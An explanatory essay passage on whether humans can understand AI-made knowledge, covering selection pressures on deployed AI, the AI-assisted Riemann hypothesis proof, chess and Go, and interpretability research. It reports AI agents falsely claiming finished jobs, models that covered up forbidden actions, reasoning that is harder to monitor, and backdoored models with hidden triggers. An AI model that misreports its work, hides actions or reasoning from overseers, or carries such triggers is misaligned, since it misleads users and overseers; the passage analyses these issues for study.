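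Ray argued that selection by preset criteria "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms cannot succeed in ways the experimenter never thought of. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly contradicts him, since its agents developed features that nobody had specified. But those features became common because they helped with coding, whereas the parasites in Ray's Tierra simulation could spread without being useful to anyone.

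Ray also worried that evolving machine code, if released, could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Tierra's programs therefore ran only on a simulated computer with its own machine language, and on a real computer they were only data. Today's AI agents are useful largely because they can run ordinary software and reach the internet, so the same barrier would make most of them useless.

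### How to tell whether selection is steering deployed systems

Deployed AI systems fall between these two cases. Companies design them, but users, prices and rivals affect which versions survive. In his first reply to *Evolvable AI*, Boudry wrote that deception would count as truly Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, passed on their deceptiveness, and benefited from it in the environment where selection takes place.

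The Price equation can be used to check this for deception or any other trait, because it separates the effect of which versions spread from the effect of the changes developers make to them. Suppose half the agents on a market falsely report finishing a job in 2% of cases and the other half in 10%, for an average of 6%. Customers rarely notice, and the less honest agents seem more productive, so developers base three new versions on each less honest agent for every one they base on a more honest agent. If the new versions were exact copies, the average would rise to 8%, so the selection term is +2 percentage points.

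Suppose the developers are also trying to fix the fault, and each new version makes false reports one percentage point less often than its parent. The mutation term is then −1, and the average in the next generation is 7%. The agents have become less honest even though every developer was trying to make them more honest. If the developers had removed three points on average, the figure would have fallen to 5%, and they would have succeeded.

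The strongest evidence of selection would therefore be a trait that kept spreading for several generations while developers' records showed that they were trying to remove it, with the systems that had the trait leaving more successors than those that didn't. An investigator would need to know which version each system came from, how often it showed the trait and how many later versions developers based on it. Pilgrim and colleagues had such records for every prompt. Companies have at least some of these records for their own models but seldom publish them.

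Investigators would need to check even a clear result against other explanations. Retraining might produce the trait by accident, just as rewording may have raised accuracy in the neutral condition, so they would also need to see how the trait changed in versions nobody had favoured. Users might want the trait, since many people enjoy flattery, and Boudry could then fairly call its spread breeding. Or the trait might spread only because it accompanied something else, just as wrong answers accompanied low token use. Companies could test for this by releasing two versions that differed only in the trait and seeing which one customers kept.

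A change in market incentives would provide another test. Suppose a large platform began fining agents for false reports, and the average rate of such reports fell before any developer had altered a model, because dishonest versions lost customers. Selection would then be the most likely cause. If the rate instead followed developers' stated aims regardless of market incentives, the designers would still be in control.

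## What people have understood of superhuman mathematics and play

When Rees compared humans with mice, he was thinking of insights that only a superior mind could reach. Mathematics now offers some real cases, because AI systems have helped to settle questions that had defeated the best mathematicians. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

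### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except one and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are below any given number. Below one million, it predicts about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that the number of primes never strays too far from this prediction.

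Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 using the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1/1*ˢ* + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

If *s* is 2, the terms add up to about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had found that multiplying one factor for each prime gives the same total. The factor for 2 accounts for the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the factors together account for each number once. The function therefore contains information about the primes, although primes don't appear in its definition. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) presents these steps with interactive pictures and a text that Claude wrote.

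Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and asked where its value is zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of ½.

Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the predicted number of primes, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. For primes up to *x*, a zero with real part ½ adds a wave that grows like *x*^0.5, while a zero with real part 0.8 would add one that grows like *x*^0.8. When *x* is 10²⁴, *x*^0.5 is a trillion and *x*^0.8 is about 16 million trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the predicted number of primes below 10²⁴ is accurate to about one part in eight billion.

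Hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". A proof makes all those results secure, but mathematicians also wanted one because it might explain why the zeros line up.

### What the computer check established

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, but no written proof. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so people can know that the conclusion follows without reading the code.

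The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
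4. Several independent checkers accept the proof as valid.

The third check rules out code that redefines a term, such as "zero", to make the hypothesis trivial. For the fourth, two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. Those checks also covered a broader theorem about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19.

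The hypothesis is therefore true, with about as much certainty as mathematics can offer. But a few days later, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his remark as a good description of a strange situation.

A much easier theorem shows the difference. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A computer can check this from the fact that *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². This proves the theorem, but many people see why it is true only when they draw a square of dots and notice that each odd number is the L-shaped border that makes the square one size larger. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have an enormously long equivalent of the algebra and are still looking for an equivalent of the picture.

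### How much of the proof people can explain

The outline is easier to follow than the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three steps:

1. Number theory puts an upper limit on a certain weighted count of primes. The limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of *x*.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above ½, its wave would eventually push the count above the limit. So there is no such zero.
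3. These zeros come in mirror-image pairs. One with real part 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7, which step 2 rules out. So every one of them has real part ½.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit.

Even there, the strategy recognisably builds on earlier work. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a simpler, related statement by counting the points on certain curves. He constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 50 times over at each point, there can be at most 20 points.

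Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of the derivative. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the range of numbers considered, so primes up to a million would need about a thousand. A number theorist can understand this plan without being able to explain why every step works. Maier wrote on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end.

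Readable accounts began to appear almost immediately. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes and their powers. It reduces that limit to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright. McBurnett lists two shorter texts, Rubinstein's 45-page outline of a shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that specifies which steps it takes on trust. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but notes that it does not derive the arithmetic bound the result depends on.

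Rubinstein and Holtz therefore stop at much the same point. Buzzard's remark still applies to the main estimate, though people can now follow how the rest of the argument uses it. The proof has attracted plenty of interest. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss it.

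AI systems drafted several of these accounts, which creates a new risk that Lean can certify a theorem while the explanation people read is wrong. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an earlier OpenAI result on fluid flow. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. Someone still has to check the written explanation by understanding it.

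### Whether the length came from the idea

A proof may be long because the idea needs the space or because nobody has tidied it up, and most of the length here came from a lack of tidying. Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke. The true length was about 60,000 pages, and he had let the Lean version grow on purpose because he found big numbers funny. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

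He was right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks confirmed it the next day. More than 99.5% of the original lines were unnecessary. At 40 lines a page, the original proof would fill 425,000 pages and the new one 1,900.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the gain in readability. The 76,000-line version is the compact edition, and the edition meant for readers has about 300,000 lines, or 7,500 pages at the same rate. Shortening code also doesn't explain it, so Rubinstein's thirteen statements would need explaining however few lines Lean took to prove them.

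The breadth of the proof is harder to attribute to haste. In a Quanta report that Torres summarises, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Few people know all of that, so explaining the proof fully will probably take a group, as explaining a Boeing 747 does. Later work may also reduce its breadth, but nobody has shown that yet.

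Human proofs have been through the same process. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored the work. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages 25 years later. Stepanov's method was also a simplification, since André Weil had proved the same kind of result almost thirty years before with much more advanced mathematics. By that standard, two weeks is too short to judge how hard Alpöge's proof will be to understand.

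### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem, shows that a result can be very hard to find and still easy to verify. It concerns maps that use polynomials to move points. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) moves the point (1, 2) to (5, 2). Another polynomial map undoes this by subtracting *y*². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches small regions, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

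By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant, confirms that it is constant, and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because there is no way to tell which of the two points to go back to. Algebra software can do the calculation in moments.

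Finding the map is harder. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree up to seven, have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be a whole number from −2 to 2, there would be more than 10²⁵¹ possibilities. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, noted that brute force was very unlikely to have found it. In July he published an explanation of the counterexample, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

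People could understand this example because the object is small enough to keep in mind while they work out where it came from. So human understanding does not have to fall behind in proportion to how far machines surpass people at discovery.

### OpenAI's results and the work of digestion

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is to determine whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. On 3 September 2026, while the problem was still open, Terence Tao (2026) warned that AI might solve it in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Engineers already know well what their fluid simulations can and can't do, so the answer itself would change little in practice. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would have to invent to solve it.

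OpenAI announced a solution five days later. Its AI-generated proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time if an outside force pushes the fluid. The same day, Tao (2026) described a related result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, which also contained "significant AI input". Buckmaster had explained the main ideas to him by phone.

Those ideas can be summarized in a paragraph. The construction starts with a broad, slow pattern of flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The broad flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates. The construction then adds a still finer ripple, and the process repeats. If the stages took half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many of them would finish within one second. Tao also notes that the two men had spent weeks reworking the arguments into an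 acceptable form. Their result was understandable partly because experts had spent that time on it, although they had to publish before they had finished.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. People could read the proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. A stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force, was readable but incomplete, according to Torres. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Alpöge had a great deal of help from AI on all three, so the use of AI doesn't by itself determine whether people can follow a proof.

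Mathematicians could also fall behind because there are too many manuscripts to study, even if they could understand any single one. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 significant results, while the Quanta reporting in Torres's summary counts 377, most of them from a single prompt. If a team of specialists needed a month to work through and explain each manuscript, one team would need about sixty years to finish, and finishing within a year would take about sixty teams.

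Tao had anticipated this in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer. McBurnett quotes him as saying that mathematics will pass from "an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance". He wants mathematicians to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for "proof digestion", by which he means explaining, refereeing, publishing and improving proofs. He thinks the most valuable of these is improving a proof until the result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

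AI could do some of this work too. Tao calls its record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past interesting ones. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more optimistic, and in an essay that McBurnett describes, they imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form that suits humans, with mathematicians as its interpreters. Etingof discloses that he consults part-time for Anthropic. The shortening of the Riemann proof partly supports their view, since Claude helped to do in days what might have taken people years. But the readable accounts, which AI also helped to write, still have a gap at the hardest point.

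### How widely AI proofs range

AI proofs may be hard to follow because they combine more areas of mathematics than any one person knows. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tested this idea on five proofs written in Lean. AI helped find two, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Humans found the other three: Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Tao and three colleagues proved in 2023.

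With Claude's help, Zador sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned each proof's files to those fields. One measure is the effective number of fields, which would be 4 for a proof with its steps spread evenly over four fields and close to 1 for a proof with nearly all its steps in a single field. The other is the share of links between steps that join two different fields. The Riemann proof scored highest on both measures, with 12 effective fields and 29% of its links joining different fields.

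Zador says that he is not a mathematician and that software produced the whole map automatically. It sorted each file by its name and the names of the results inside. The sorting was rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. Without those two, the comparison is between one AI proof and two human ones, on very different kinds of problems. The Riemann proof might also have scored high because it was so untidy, as proofs with many needless detours tend to draw on more fields. Alpöge, a number theorist, guided much of the search, so not all of the breadth came from Claude.

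Perhaps more importantly, Zador remarks that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, its difficulty comes from the number of known ideas it combines. That fits the argument from scale much better than it fits McGinn's closure, in which a mind cannot form the necessary concepts at all.

Zador connects this with his view that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads, as Newton's law of gravity is. A larger theory may predict just as well without giving the same feeling. On this view, the Riemann proof could become understandable if it were shortened, although the compact edition suggests that the number of lines is not quite the right measure.

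### Whether a proof has to give insight

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that mathematicians should ask for more than certainty. They raised the matter after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, return to it after Alpöge's announcement. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

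1. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true.
2. Mathematicians could pass those ideas on, and others could build on them.
3. A proof also let each reader see for herself that the theorem was true, without having to take anyone's word for it.
4. A formal proof can establish a theorem even if no human grasps its ideas.
5. Mathematicians should therefore reconsider whether formal proof is the ideal, and what they want from proofs.

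The first four steps are largely right, and the Riemann proof is the clearest example of the fourth. Whether to call it a "proof" or only a certificate is partly a question of wording. Both sides accept that the code doesn't replace an explanation. The communities that certified it wrote that they looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, expects distilling the proof to take years.

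The third step is less secure than it looks. In principle, a person could check Alpöge's code by hand. At a minute a line, eight hours a day, the original would take about 97 years and the compact edition about five months. Many lines would take far longer than a minute, and at the end the person might still not know why the theorem was true. So being able to check a proof for oneself is a different benefit from gaining insight from it. No one checks all of human mathematics this way either. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and most mathematicians who use it take it on trust. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians rely on each other outside their own fields, but they think it matters that checking is possible.

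Readable arguments can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page argument for the same hypothesis, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it proved nothing. Masullo's text had the form that De Toffoli and Duede value, but it was Alpöge's proof, which had none of that form, that settled the question.

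Calling the idea "empty" also seems premature, because it transfers to new problems. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to zeta functions for whole families of other number systems. Its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalised as part of it. If mathematicians could extend the method without AI, that would be better evidence of human understanding.

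Others are more hopeful. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on formal proof, wrote before the Riemann announcement that he found mathematicians' response to AI "generally positive and encouraging", even though their working lives were bound to change. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) opens with a remark by the philosopher Howard Stein that mathematics had a "second birth" in the nineteenth century. People went on doing mathematics after that profound change, which is a reason to expect mathematicians to adapt again, though it doesn't show that they will understand what machines discover.

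### What players have learned from chess and Go programs

Machines surpassed people at board games much earlier, so there has been more time to see what people can learn from them. According to Nautilus, top chess grandmasters now use programs as coaches, and more people play chess than ever. The game's popularity shows that people still enjoy it, but finding out whether they understand the machines' play requires testing them.

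In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero. AlphaZero had learned chess without human games, so it might have found ideas that people had missed. The researchers compared activity inside its neural network along lines of play it preferred and lines it rejected, and treated each pattern that separated the two as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if a second neural network could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions.

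Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

This study is close to the test for alien concepts in which an AI teaches both another AI and people, and here the people passed. But four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the gain could have come from practice with that type of puzzle. Choosing the right move is also weaker evidence of understanding than explaining it. The main limitation is that the researchers wanted ideas worth teaching, so they discarded concepts that the second network couldn't learn. The study therefore can't show whether AlphaZero also has ideas that nobody could be taught.

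Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Human moves improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

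In a smaller study of about 750,000 professional moves, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that players improved most in the early part of the game. Players may have had most to learn there, because traditional teaching was most open to doubt in the opening. The improvement may also reflect memorisation, since openings are the easiest part of the game to memorise, and a player who has memorised a program's openings will score well when that program rates the moves.

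One change in Go openings suggests that players have done more than memorise programs' moves. Teachers used to warn against invading the corner very early, because the opponent gets a strong wall of stones facing the centre in return. Programs invaded early anyway, and professionals now do it routinely. They can explain in ordinary terms that the wall is worth less than they used to think, and players can apply that lesson in positions they have never memorised. In the middle of a game, however, a program's choice may depend on thousands of variations, and players often have to accept a move without such an explanation.

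### Delay and barrier

The delay in understanding varies widely. People could check the Jacobian counterexample immediately. Experts needed weeks to put the ideas behind Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on fluids into readable form. Go players have been learning from programs for years and still can't explain many of their moves. In early December 2026, mathematicians knew that the main estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was true and could see what it was for, but nobody had published a readable proof of it. They had representational access to the theorem but not yet an explanation of it, let alone an imaginative understanding.

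None of these cases shows a barrier to human understanding, because mathematics, chess and Go have not yet produced a concept that experts still couldn't grasp after good teaching and plenty of time. The Riemann proof uses concepts that people invented, and its length shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days. The case for a barrier would be much stronger if number theorists who knew every ingredient had worked on the compact version for thirty years and still couldn't explain the main estimate.

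However, these examples could hardly have revealed the kind of limit Wolpert has in mind, which concerns questions we can't even ask. Chess and Go have rules that a child can learn. People chose the mathematical problems and stated them in human terms, and Lean accepts only proofs in a logic that people devised.

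## Whether people understand the minds they already make

People invented chess and chose which theorems to prove, but nobody chose the concepts inside the programs that now play chess and prove theorems. Those programs are therefore a better place to look for ideas that humans lack. They are also a reason to question the word "designed". Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, training data and training goal, but training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, says that people specify how models learn "but not what they learn".

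If design means predicting what a change will do before making it, engineers design only part of a neural network. They can predict fairly well that more training will reduce its errors, but hardly ever what a particular weight will end up doing.

### Gradient descent, selection and blueprints

The usual method of training is gradient descent. Imagine a network with a single weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. Engineers want it to output 6 when the input is 2, so *w* should be 3, but it starts at 1. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, which is how fast the error changes as *w* changes. Here the slope is −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. The training program raises *w* by a twentieth of the slope's size, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. The slope is now gentler, so the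 next step is smaller and takes *w* to 2.28. Further steps bring *w* as close to 3 as needed.

A language model learns the same way from text. It predicts the next word or piece of a word, then the training program calculates the slopes for all the weights at once and adjusts each weight slightly. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a system that can write essays and computer programs.

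Natural selection has no gradient to follow, so someone who bred networks would have to change the weights at random, test the results and keep the best. In a network with a billion weights, a small random change typically alters the error tens of thousands of times less than a gradient step of the same size, and half the time it increases the error. A single training run also doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because it continuously changes one network, with no population or offspring. Selection can occur later, when laboratories choose which finished models to build on.

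But gradient descent, like selection, has no foresight. It follows the slope at the network's current position, much as each stage of the eye had to benefit the animal that had it. It keeps whatever reduces the error and leaves no record of why it worked. An engineer who designs a camera can say what each lens is for because she chose to put it there, but if part of a trained network has a purpose, someone has to discover it afterwards. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind their systems' abilities.

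The objection is therefore right about the weights, but people do design the purpose and general structure of present AI, if not its details. A network trained on chess games, for example, will play chess, as its makers intended. Present AI still falls short of Sutton's age of design, in which makers understand the intelligence they make.

### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett called what such systems have "competence without comprehension", and made it a central theme of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). In his Atlantic essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he credits the discovery to Darwin and Turing. Darwin showed that living things could be well designed without a designer. Before Turing, computers were people who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that the work could be reduced to mechanical steps that require no understanding.

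*Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of the book, explains that Dennett uses "comprehension" to mean grasping the reasons behind something, as people can. Dennett compares a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks surprisingly similar. Both have their shapes for reasons, but only Gaudí could think about his reasons and improve on them.

Like the termites, people often make things without understanding how they work. In the nineteenth century, one Aboriginal people in Australia followed an elaborate recipe to make flour from a tough fern. Only a few of the steps made the food digestible, and no one in the group knew exactly which. Dennett thinks that such practices spread by a process like natural selection, and that culture became less Darwinian as people learned to criticise ideas and invent better ones. Deep learning partly reverses this change.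 Engineers can now use software to choose a car's design without being able to explain the choice. According to *Mental Evolution*, Dennett did not fear runaway AI, but he worried that people might become unable to understand their own creations.

Dennett places cultural changes on three scales: how well people comprehend them, how much the search depends on chance, and how far someone directs it from above. The review gives the example of a company that uses machine learning to discover that a cancer drug also helps to prevent dementia. The company directs the search and leaves little to chance, but nobody knows how the drug helps to prevent dementia. Training a language model is much the same. It shares low comprehension with natural selection, but little of the randomness. Dennett's scales are therefore more precise than the review's description of parts of culture as becoming "re-Darwinized",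 which is misleading if it suggests that training works by random variation.

The undated essay *top down intelligent design*, on the website of the book *Plato and the Nerd*, argues that even ordinary software evolves along with its users rather than coming from top-down design. On this view, software spreads because it brings its users benefits such as income. That may explain which programs survive, but a programmer can usually explain what a line of code does, which no one can do for most of the weights in a language model.

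Dennett's account describes how people come to have things they don't understand, but doesn't imply that they will never understand them. Researchers have since found that mixing the flour with ash was one of the steps that mattered.

### What researchers have explained

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard for success: someone understands a network's mechanisms if she can use that knowledge to predict what the network will do, even with unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network.

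One of the most thoroughly studied cases is how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "After Katie and Vanessa went to the park, Vanessa gave a ball to", where the answer should be "Katie". Researchers traced this ability to a circuit, a small part of the network that does a particular job. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between words. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

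In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this circuit and three found by automated methods account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They replaced all activity outside each circuit with average values and compared the resulting answers with the whole model's. The circuits gave the same answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The original 26-head circuit matched 15.2% of the errors. On most of the other errors it gave the correct name, so it was a better explanation of how the task can be done than of what the model did.

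A single overall score would have hidden this gap. In one test, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could have failed to reproduce any of them and still matched the model more than 99% of the time. Errors may be harder to reproduce because they tend to be close calls, which a slight disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers and still found a gap in every version of the name test.

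Restoring 63 more components, each a head acting at a particular place in the sentence, let the circuit reproduce 169 of the 225 errors instead of 32, with little loss on the correct answers. This made the explanation more accurate but much more complicated. Even a perfect account would cover only the choice between two names in one kind of sentence, a tiny part of what the model can do.

Research on larger models usually covers more of what a model does, but in less detail. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude for concepts that it was ready to put into words. Their technique estimates how a slight change in the network's internal activity would affect the words it is likely to produce. For example, if a user asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a pattern linked to "spider" might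 become active even though the model wrote only "eight".

Gurnee and colleagues altered the patterns as well as observing them, which helps to distinguish a cause of the model's reasoning from something that merely accompanies it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude's descriptions of what it is thinking about match these patterns, and that instructions to think about something can change the patterns. Nobody programmed this arrangement, which "emerged on its own" during training. Gurnee and colleagues describe the patterns as a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing, so most of what goes on in the network cannot be read this way.

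In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) returned to studying individual neurons, the basic units of a neural network. Many researchers had given up on interpreting these because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. In an open model with eight billion weights, one neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes the word "John".

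They tested their readings of neurons by switching the neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure measures how readable individual neurons are, not how much of the model's behaviour they explain, so people could have a clear label for every neuron and still not know what thousands of them do together.

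### Why researchers stopped aiming for a complete explanation

In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025.

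One reason Lindsey gives is urgency, since AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was going on inside them at the time. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

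These reasons suggest that neither team expected a full explanation soon enough to meet its immediate needs. They don't imply that one is impossible, since a team can postpone a project because something else matters more. Partial knowledge can still be useful. Barez and colleagues cite work on models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. Ordinary tests of behaviour could miss the problem, but researchers could detect signs of it in the models' internal activity without fully understanding the models.

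### Youth, size or missing concepts

People might understand so little about these networks because the field is young, in which case more research would solve the problem. If the reason is the networks' size, better tools and more researchers would help. If the networks use concepts that humans lack, the problem might be permanent.

The field's youth explains some of it. Basic methods are still improving quickly. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* a better version of the technique that Gurnee and colleagues had introduced in July. But Barez and colleagues trace attempts to interpret neural networks back to the 1980s, so youth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

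There is stronger evidence that larger models are harder to understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another review, notes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. Barez and colleagues report that training one of the more detailed tools on a nine-billion-weight model can take thousands of hours of chip time, and that the tool still cannot be used on the largest models. The number of parts is less of an obstacle than the number of ways they can interact. The model that Shone and Dunlap studied has about 459,000 neurons in the layers they examined. If labelling each neuron took a person ten minutes, a hundred people could finish in about three months. But those neurons form more than 100 billion pairs, and much of the model's behaviour depends on far larger groups.

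Even tiny networks can be hard to read. Networks store more concepts than they have separate places for, so the concepts overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the consequences in a single-layer model. Overlap can make unrelated parts look strongly connected, so even when the concepts are familiar, someone reading the weights has to work out which connections matter.

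The same is true of methods, as shown by a small network that learned to add on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4. A person would probably get 16 and subtract 12. The network instead learned to treat numbers as rotations, in effect turning by 270 degrees and then by 210, which ends at 120 degrees, or four o'clock. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. Nobody had expected it, but it used mathematics that people already knew.

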